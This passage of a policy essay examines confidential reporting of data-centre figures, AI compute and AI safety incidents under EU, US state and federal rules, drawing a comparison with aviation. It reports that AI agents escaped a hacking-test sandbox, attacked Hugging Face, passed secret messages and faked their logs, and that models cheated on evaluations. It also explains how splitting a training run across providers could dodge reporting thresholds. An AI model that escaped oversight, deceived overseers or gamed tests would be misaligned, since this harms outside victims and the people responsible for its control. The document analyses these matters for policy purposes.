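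The adopted clause requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual data centres confidential and classifies it as commercially sensitive, which lets officials refuse requests for documents and for environmental information. The lobby groups' version would also have kept each site's efficiency ratios secret, but the final clause does not mention them. The Commission rejected DIGITALEUROPE's request that authorities erase each site's figures within two years.

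DIGITALEUROPE gave two main reasons for secrecy. Competitors could work out a cloud company's hardware and services from details such as the number of server racks, especially if they saw all the figures together. Attackers could use electricity and data-traffic figures to choose important targets.

These reasons are more convincing for some figures than for others. Data traffic may reveal what a site does for its customers, and a study for the Commission had advised against publishing it for individual sites. A site's annual water use reveals much less about its customers or equipment. The Commission could have protected the sensitive figures and published the rest, but the clause covers all the figures.

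Officials have relied on the clause. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities of their duty of confidentiality and said the Commission had so far refused every request for the data. An EU official later told the journalists that the Commission had received many comments on confidentiality and had adopted a text that reflected them. Microsoft replied that it supported greater transparency and was taking further steps towards it, while protecting confidential business information.

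### A low response rate

People close to the matter say the Commission's internal reason for keeping each site's figures secret is that operators might stop reporting if it published them. Bank supervisors make the same argument about candour, but so far most operators have not reported even with secrecy. Schmidt and Joyner put the number of reporting sites at about 770, or 36 percent of those eligible, which implies that nearly 1,400 had not reported. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

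The Commission could still be right, because publication might have reduced the low rate further. But weak penalties may explain the rate better than fear of publication. EUDCA's *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) notes that each member state sets its own penalties, and that a state that had not yet put the directive into national law would probably have none. An operator that faces no penalty can save work by ignoring the deadline, whether or not anyone else will see its figures.

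The gaps make the published totals hard to interpret. Reported electricity use was 20.7 TWh in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, a Greek news report. The 2024 total was therefore about 16.4 TWh, or about a quarter of the 68 TWh that the International Energy Agency estimated for all data centres in the EU that year, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Part of the difference comes from sites below 500 kW, which do not have to report.

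The 26 percent increase could mean that data centres used more electricity, that more of them filed reports, or both. Readers can partly check this because the Commission also publishes the number of reporting sites, but they cannot follow the same sites from one year to the next, as the Commission can.

The Commission can also use the individual reports to find mistakes. If an operator reports 8 GWh for the whole site and 10 GWh for its computers, one of the figures must be wrong, since the site total includes the computers.

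### Legal objections and the new labels

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The convention allows governments to protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

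The convention protects access to information about emissions more strongly than access to other environmental information. It is less clear whether this would help someone who asked for a data centre's electricity use, because the emissions may come from a distant power station. A clause that declares every figure confidential in advance leaves officials little discretion.

On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause, which they called unlawful. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the Commission was then revising the rules and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, by campaigners who had compared the texts, says that technology companies were also citing the EU clause to argue for similar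 secrecy in German law.

On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a compromise. From August 2027, its database would produce a public label for each data centre with at least 500 kW of computing equipment. The label would grade the site's energy and water efficiency from A to G. A site with a PUE of 1.15 or less would get an A for energy, and one above 1.9 would get a G. The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that the site's other figures would remain confidential. Operators would no longer have to report data traffic, one of the figures they considered most sensitive. The Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to object but could not amend the text.

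The labels would show how efficiently a site runs but not how much it consumes. Two data centres with a PUE of 1.15 would both get an A, even if one consumed 5.75 GWh a year and the other 575 GWh. People who live nearby would still not know how much electricity or water the site uses.

Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, filed a complaint against the EU about a week after the Commission proposed the labels, as it explains in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee was due to decide in November whether it could hear the complaint. According to iEnergeia's *Ευρωβουλευτές ΠΑΣΟΚ προς Κομισιόν*, four Greek members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether it would publish each site's power, energy and water figures and keep only the truly sensitive ones confidential.

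### The American proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements for AI models and computing clusters rather than data centre buildings. The Bureau mainly administers export controls. It based the proposal on President Biden's 2023 executive order and the Defense Production Act.

An American company would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if it was doing either of the following, or planned to do so within six months:

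- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of more than 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines

A cluster at that threshold would need about 100,000 chips, each running at 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or less than 12 days. Real training runs reach only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40 percent the same run would take about 29 days.

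After a notification, the Bureau would have sent the company questions about its training activities, its security measures, who held the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The Bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

Supporters argued that the government needed this information to judge whether the armed forces and their suppliers could rely on the most advanced models, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. The government could not have judged either from a total for all the companies. Collecting reports from a few companies rather than thousands of software firms would also have kept the cost down.

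Critics of the order, including Republican members of Congress, objected that the Defense Production Act was meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise a new technology. Others worried that quarterly reports would be a burden, or that hackers might steal them. The legal objection concerned the President's authority to demand the reports, so it would apply much less if Congress required them by law. Less frequent reports would have reduced the burden, but a company can finish a large training run within a few months, so annual reports could have arrived long after the run ended.

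President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. The proposal therefore produced no regular reports and no evidence of how well companies would have complied.

California's SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold, but only to decide which developers the law covers. Those developers do not have to tell the state how much compute they used.

### Notifying the Commission of large models

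The EU AI Act requires reports about individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. A developer that plans its training carefully may therefore have to do so before training ends.

The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, but it must still notify the Commission. It must also keep technical documents that state the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The duty to notify took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later.

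The public gets less detail. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 78 protects trade secrets in developers' reports. A reader could learn from the list that a model exceeded the threshold without learning whether it used 2 × 10^25 operations or 50 times as many.

The Commission also receives two sets of figures, under the AI Act and the data-centre rules, that are hard to match. An AI Act notification identifies a developer and a model, while a data-centre report identifies a building and its operator. If a developer rented chips in a colocation centre, the centre's report might not show which customer had used them. The developer may also have trained the model outside Europe, since the AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained.

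### Cloud providers and their customers

Cloud companies could help to link a data centre to the developer using it. A provider knows which customer rented its chips, how many and for how long, even if it cannot see what the customer's software does. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers should check the identity of their largest customers and alert the government to those training very advanced models. Banks already follow similar "know your customer" rules to detect money laundering.

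In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, and the department had not finalized it when Biden left office.

A provider can estimate the most computation a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed and the rental time. A customer that rents 50,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second for 60 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The amount used for training would be lower if the customer used some of the chips to serve an existing model or left some idle.

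Suppose the customer instead divided the work equally among three providers. Each would see at most about 0.9 × 10^26 operations, below a reporting threshold of 10^26. If the threshold were low enough for the providers to report these amounts by customer, a regulator could add them up. If each provider reported only a total for all its customers, the regulator could not tell that part of each total belonged to the same firm. Splitting one training run among separate clusters is technically difficult, though, so this way of avoiding reporting may be less common than using a subsidiary's name.

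In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a narrower rule for certain advanced chips sold to China. To get an export licence, a company has to show, among other things, that the total computing power of a product it ships to China will be at most half the total it ships to American customers. The buyer also needs procedures for checking the individual users who will access the chips remotely.

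### Who owns AI compute

In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Google might have AI chips equivalent to more than a million Nvidia H100s, then the leading AI chip. It put Microsoft at about 500,000, and Meta and Amazon at hundreds of thousands each. These figures are out of date because companies have bought many more chips since then, but they can show how the p-percent rule would work in such a concentrated industry.

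Suppose Google has 1,000 units, Microsoft 500, Meta 400 and Amazon 300, where one unit is the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The figures for Meta and Amazon are invented. If a regulator published the total of 2,200, Microsoft could subtract its own 500 and estimate Google's holdings at 1,700, which is 700 too high. With p set at 20, the rule requires an error of at least 200, so the regulator could publish the total. Including the chips of smaller cloud companies and governments would make publication safer still.

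But the companies' rivals can also read Epoch's estimates, so the regulator should use the stricter version of the rule, which allows for what rivals already know. Under this version, more accurate public estimates can make an official total less safe to publish. If Epoch's estimates have an error of 30 percent, the regulator can publish the total as long as Meta and Amazon hold at least 667 units between them, and they hold 700. If the error is 25 percent, they need 800, so the regulator must withhold the total.

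A breakdown by type of chip would be riskier. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has historically owned most of them, so a national total for TPUs would be close to Google's own figure. A total for large training runs could cause the same problem, since very few developers carry them out. If three developers used 5, 4 and 0.5 × 10^26 operations in a quarter, the second could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the first's compute at 5.5 × 10^26. That estimate would be only 10 percent too high, so the regulator would have to withhold the total.

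The owner of a chip is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models largely on chips that belong to cloud companies, so a table of owners would list this computation under the cloud companies.

### Installed capacity and what the chips are doing

A national total for installed chips shows how much computation a country could do, but not how much it did or for what purpose. Europe's figures allow a rough estimate of how heavily computing equipment was used. For example, equipment with a power demand of 1,000 MW could use at most 8,760 GWh in a year, so if it used 4,380 GWh, it ran at half load on average. That average could mean that every site ran at half load, or that half the sites ran at full load while the rest stood idle.

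Regulators could not tell from the total computation what the chips were doing either. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 90 days they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. The table shows four ways developers might use this computation, and how many training runs would exceed the American and European thresholds in each case.

| Use of the chips over 90 days | Runs above 10^26 | Runs above 10^25 |
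|---|---|---|
| One run of 3 × 10^26 operations | 1 | 1 |
| 20 runs of 1.5 × 10^25 operations | 0 | 20 |
| 3,000 runs of 10^23 operations | 0 | 0 |
| Serving users of existing models, with no training | 0 | 0 |

The country's total computation would be the same in all four cases, and its electricity use would be similar. A separate total for training would rule out the last case but not distinguish among the first three.

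### Five uses for a national total

A national total is most useful for energy planning, because the electricity grid has to supply a data centre whether its chips are training models or running them. A government that knows how quickly demand is growing can plan enough power stations to meet it.

A national figure can be too coarse for grid planning. Data centres in the Dublin area use about half the local electricity supply, according to AlgorithmWatch, but a total for Ireland or the EU would not show which substations and power lines are under strain. Grid companies need to know the location and expected demand of each large site, and they normally get this information when an operator asks for a connection.

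A total, if complete, could also show whether a country had kept to a national cap. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports that would have capped most countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with exceptions for approved companies and small orders. American officials would have counted the chips as they licensed exports to particular buyers, so the national totals would have come from firm-level records. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

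A cap on chips would not limit a particular training run, since one company could use all 50,000 chips to train a single model.

Detecting one large run from a total is much harder. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A run of 10^26 operations would then use:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

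69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 97 GWh

That is less than 0.5 percent of the 20,700 GWh that European data centres reported for 2025. The total rose by about 4,300 GWh from the year before, enough for 44 such runs. A run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would use less than 10 GWh. Nobody could identify either run from the annual total, just as nobody could have identified Long-Term Capital Management from the derivatives totals.

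The Commission's size bands would not help much, because the largest includes every site above 10 MW. A cluster of 100,000 chips that draws 140 MW would be in the same band as an ordinary 11 MW data centre.

A regulator needs firm-level data, usually from more than one firm, to attribute a training run to a developer. A site report can identify the building, a cloud provider's records can identify the customer, and the developer's records can identify the model. If any of these is missing, the regulator may find a large amount of computation without learning who is responsible, or may know of a model without being able to check where the developer trained it.

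Public accountability also depends on figures for individual sites, which are often unavailable. In late 2025, only 44 of 186 large data centres in the Netherlands had public electricity figures and 47 had public water figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Lighthouse Reports considers the Netherlands among the most transparent countries in the EU. Annual energy and water figures for each site would let residents compare a company's promises with its record, without revealing the site's customers or models.

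### Checking declared totals from outside

Satellite images can show when a company builds a data centre, how large it is, and how many cooling units, generators and electrical connections it has. Analysts can use these details, sometimes with building permits, to estimate the site's maximum power. Outsiders cannot tell from the images whether the chips inside are training a model, and they may not know which chips the site uses.

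Estimates of a site's computing capacity based on its power supply depend heavily on the type of chip. A site that supplies 100 MW could hold about 71,000 older chips that each need 1.4 kW and run at 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 7 × 10^19 operations per second. The same site could hold 50,000 newer chips that each need 2 kW and run at 2.25 × 10^15, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^20. Only the cluster of newer chips would have exceeded the proposed American threshold of 10^20, though the two buildings might look the same from above.

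Electricity records are better evidence of use, because a utility can see how much power a site draws and when. Large training runs can cause a steady load or sudden swings as thousands of chips work in step, while demand from users tends to rise and fall with the time of day. These patterns may suggest what a site is doing, but batteries can smooth them out, and a site may run several customers' work at once. AlgorithmWatch says that data centres increasingly run on their own gas generators, whose output would not appear in records of grid purchases. For those sites, a regulator would also need fuel data.

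Chip sales give a third check. A few companies design most advanced AI chips, and even fewer factories make them, so their records could give a good estimate of how many exist. The chips' locations are harder to establish, because buyers can resell them or ship them through another country. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The wide range reflects how little outsiders can track chips after they leave the first buyer. Google's TPUs are also difficult to count from sales, because the company uses many of them itself.

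If a country declares 10 million chips and outside analysts can check the number only to within 5 percent, 500,000 chips could go unreported without anyone noticing, enough for five clusters of 100,000. Public information about individual clusters has even larger gaps. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their survey of about 500 AI supercomputers covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

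Outside evidence is better suited to finding undeclared data centres. A large data centre needs land, a power supply and cooling, all of which are hard to hide. European authorities could compare satellite images, building permits and grid connections with the roughly 770 sites in the Commission's database, and then write to the operators that had not reported. This check requires a database that identifies each site, as the Commission's does.

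## Reporting AI capabilities and safety incidents

A regulator can add up training compute across developers, but not capabilities. If one developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations and another uses 2 × 10^26, the total is 5 × 10^26. But ten models that each solve a tenth of the problems in a chemistry test may all solve the same tenth, in which case the ten together solve no more of the test than one does.

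An average is also a poor guide to risk, because the danger comes mainly from the most capable or least controlled model. Suppose five developers' newest models take a test of hacking skill, and the regulator considers any score above 70 dangerous. The models score 35, 40, 45, 50 and 80. Their average is 50, well below the threshold, even though one model is dangerous. The highest score, or a count of the models above 70, would show that there is a dangerous model but not who developed it.

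Averages can also hide a powerful model with weak safeguards. Suppose a regulator rates two models from 0 to 100 on capability and on the strength of their safeguards. If Model A gets 80 on both and Model B gets 20 on both, the powerful model has strong safeguards. If the safeguard ratings are swapped, the powerful model gets only 20 for safeguards. The average capability and average safeguard ratings are 50 in both cases, so the regulator needs both ratings for each model to tell the cases apart.

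### What California collects

California's SB 53 requires reports from individual developers. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents, which the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, divides into four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
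- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not include deception during a test designed to bring it out.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

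Reporting then works as follows:

1. The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.
2. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This may be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES.
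3. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but does not have to.
4. Cal OES reviews the reports. From January 2027 it also summarises them in the anonymised annual report described earlier, which must leave out sensitive details and anything that other laws forbid the state to disclose.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they tell it they will follow another reasonable schedule. These summaries matter because a developer's staff usually have access to its most capable models before anyone else does.

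An earlier version of the bill would have made much more information public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, that version would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, with redactions where necessary. The committee also wanted the Attorney General to publish the annual summary of incidents. The final law requires Cal OES to send its annual report to the legislature and the governor, but does not itself require Cal OES to publish it.

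The annual report may also omit some incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may let developers follow a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule does not require them to tell California. The text on Counsel Stack has no provision for adding incidents reported only under the federal rule to the state's total.

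### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53 but set shorter deadlines. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write more detailed rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office will recommend any changes to the law in its annual report, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

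Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour reporting limit. Developers must send their reports to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for these duties. The state's first annual report on incidents is due a year later, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a guide by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

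Illinois also requires independent audits. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send that copy to the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The regulator therefore seems to get little from the audit that the public cannot read, unless the state uses other powers to see the full version.

In the European Union, most of the detail on reporting is in a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. A developer that has signed the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk, normally before it offers the model in the EU. The report describes the model, assesses its risks, lists the safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer must update the report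 if the risks change materially, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. The developer publishes a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. After the first report, they must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and then a final report.

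| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the reports | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
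| Start of incident reporting | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | January 2029 | None required |

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also request the documents a developer has to keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. It sent its first binding requests to AI developers in August 2026. The Commission must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline. A developer that refuses to answer or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

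This is a firm-level inquiry. If the Commission had only an average risk score for all the models on the European market, it could not tell which developer to investigate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, using agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access.

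The sandbox had one link to the outside, a service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible.

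Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried it out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued that OpenAI might not have had to report it under SB 53, or under the laws in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer.

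Arnold and Llerena considered the parts of that definition in turn:

- *Deception.* The agents had broken their restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI.
- *The exception for tests.* It probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception.
- *A materially higher catastrophic risk.* This was the hardest part to establish, since one break-in with little financial damage is a long way from a disaster that kills 50 people.

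A senior Cal OES official told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the attack, as did METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations it had given access to. About 1,200 agents had found a message board on OpenAI's systems, where they left secret messages for one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers as early accounts had suggested.

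The faked logs are evidence of the deception that Arnold and Llerena could not confirm in July. They might not have changed the state's decision, because the increase in catastrophic risk would still have been disputed. But Cal OES had announced its view more than two weeks before the investigators published this evidence. A developer may likewise have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether the incident must be reported.

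The August reports had limits too. Mission Local says the investigators covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the attack. They could therefore explain a lot about the agents but much less about the company. A regulator with its own power to demand records would not have needed OpenAI's agreement on what to examine.

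### What an annual count would have conveyed

If Cal OES keeps to its view, its first annual report will not count the attack. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover other recent incidents either, including some in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into outside organisations' systems. The state could therefore report no critical safety incidents for the year, even though several companies had lost control of their models.

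A count of zero could mean that no dangerous incidents occurred, that incidents occurred but did not meet the definition, or that developers failed to report incidents that did. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anybody was complying with SB 53. Legislators could not determine this from the count.

Even if OpenAI had reported the attack and Cal OES had accepted the report, the legislature and the governor would have received the annual report in January 2027 at the earliest, more than five months after the attack. It might have listed one incident in which a model used internally had deceived its developer. By then, legislators had long known the company's name and held a hearing, and the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Hugging Face could not have learned from the count which weakness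 to repair, nor could other developers have learned which flaw the agents had used to get out.

New York and Illinois would have been even slower. Neither state's reporting rules were in force in July 2026. If a similar attack happened in July 2028, when both laws should apply, their next annual reports would be due in January 2029.

A count would be more useful for incidents that only the developer notices. Hugging Face was an outside victim and chose to speak up, but if agents escape from a sandbox and stay on the developer's own network, there may be no outside victim. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have gone out of control at companies that kept quiet about it. An anonymous total could provide that figure if the definition covered such escapes and developers reported them.

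The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a wider definition. It included any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". It also covered deception without requiring proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified under that definition.

California may return to something similar. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). In November the expert group he convened proposed wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The group also wanted developers to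 disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. The legislature had not yet acted on any of this.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also has a wider definition. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would cover unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of a developer and loss of control, even if they caused no harm.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Very few incidents will meet the present threshold, and most of those will be disasters that the government would hear about anyway. A lower threshold would produce more evidence, but developers would also have to admit to many more near misses. Anonymity might make them more willing to report these.

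### Test results without names

Evaluators can also publish what they learn from many models without identifying them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, did this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report described industry-wide trends from two years of tests on more than 30 models, generally without naming the model behind each result.

The trends were striking even without names. In early 2024 models completed about a tenth of the cybersecurity tasks that the Institute considered suitable for an apprentice, and by late 2025 the average was about half. The Institute also reported that in 2025 it had tested the first model that could complete a task normally needing an expert with more than ten years of experience. This finding is like the 80 in the earlier example, because an average for apprentice tasks could not have shown that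 one model had reached the expert level.

The Institute also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer almost any harmful question of a certain kind. It compared two unnamed models released six months apart. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours in the second. They eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

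Withholding the models' names avoided pointing attackers to the weaker one. But it also meant that a hospital or laboratory choosing between the two could not tell which was easier to misuse, and that the weaker model's developer faced no public pressure to improve it. The government was better placed, because the Institute knew the names and could speak to the developers.

Readers may also be able to guess some of the names. Only a few companies release the most capable models, the release dates are public, and developers' reports on new models sometimes mention the Institute's tests. Somebody who knows that two models came out six months apart, and that one had much stronger protection against biological misuse, could narrow the candidates to a short list. A rival developer could narrow it further by ruling out its own models.

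Arnold and Llerena quote a similar general finding by METR, which reported in 2026 that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model that was supposed to update a web application instead made a fake version and took a screenshot of it. A government can learn from the general statement that test scores may be unreliable, but not whose scores to recheck.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have signed an agreement to share information with one another about flaws that could compromise an AI system's safety or security, attempts to access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members were using the agreement.

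Such an exchange could help other developers fix a flaw quickly, and developers may be more candid with each other than with an authority that can fine them. But the agreement does not replace reporting to a regulator, because its members decide what to share and there is no public count of how often they do.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The United States has had a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses since 1976. It grew out of an accident on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

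The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other worker describes what happened on a form, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
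2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the person to ask questions.
3. They return the strip and remove details that could identify the person or the airline.
4. They put the anonymous account in a public database and, if it describes a continuing hazard, send an alert to the FAA or others who can correct it.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of an unintentional violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

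The system collects tens of thousands of reports a year, many about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. This supports the argument that confidentiality encourages candour, although the waiver of penalties may matter as much. AI developers protected only from publicity would therefore have less reason to report than pilots do.

NASA publishes anonymous accounts of individual events, which are more useful to other pilots than totals would be. A description of a confusing instruction at a particular airport can teach a pilot far more than a national count of such instructions. NASA also warns readers not to use the number of reports to judge how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. California would need to be careful with its own totals if it encouraged developers to report more near misses, since a rise may mean only that more people have decided to report.

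Airlines also pool data to compare themselves with one another. In a programme the FAA began in 2007, they contribute recordings from their aircraft and reports from their staff, and MITRE, a non-profit organisation, combines them. An airline can see whether its pilots make unstable landings more often than the industry average, but not how any particular competitor performs. AI developers could make similar comparisons, for example of how many times per million tasks their agents try to get around restrictions. They would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt and how closely to monitor their agents, since one that monitored more closely would find more attempts.

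The National Transportation Safety Board still investigates serious accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately after an accident, and it publishes reports that identify the airline, the aircraft and the flight. The confidential system covers the much larger number of events in which nobody was hurt.

Arnold and Llerena suggest something close to this for AI. They would require the most demanding reports only for the narrowest and most serious categories, and ask for basic information about a wider range of events. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that companies that look hard for problems do not suffer for finding them. For urgent cases, they propose a short notice first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the incident.

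### Anonymity among a few developers

A confidential report from an airline pilot is hard to trace because there are tens of thousands of pilots, but very few companies train the most advanced AI models. Using NASA's method, an analyst could remove OpenAI's name, the names of its models and the date from a report on the attack on Hugging Face. Readers would still know which company it was from the description of hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test and attacking a website that hosts AI models.

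Cal OES could publish only a count of incidents, without describing them, but a count can also identify a company. Suppose the annual report lists two cases of deception by a model. A developer that reported one of them knows that a rival reported the other. If newspapers have already described one case, every reader learns that there was a second, and developers that had no incidents can start to guess whose it was.

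SB 53 requires anonymity but does not set a minimum number of developers for each published total. If Cal OES followed the usual statistical rule of at least three contributors, it could publish a total for a category of incidents only if at least three developers had reported one. Serious incidents are rare under the present definition, so it would probably have to withhold the figures in most years. Withholding a figure would still reveal that at least one incident had been reported, because readers could distinguish a withheld figure from a zero.

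Adding random noise does not work well for such small numbers either, because a governor could not base an emergency decision on the result. Suppose Cal OES wanted to hide whether any single incident had happened and set ε, the measure of privacy described earlier, at 1. It would add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and round the result. The published figure would be zero or less about 30 percent of the time if there had been exactly one incident, and one or more just as often if there had been none.

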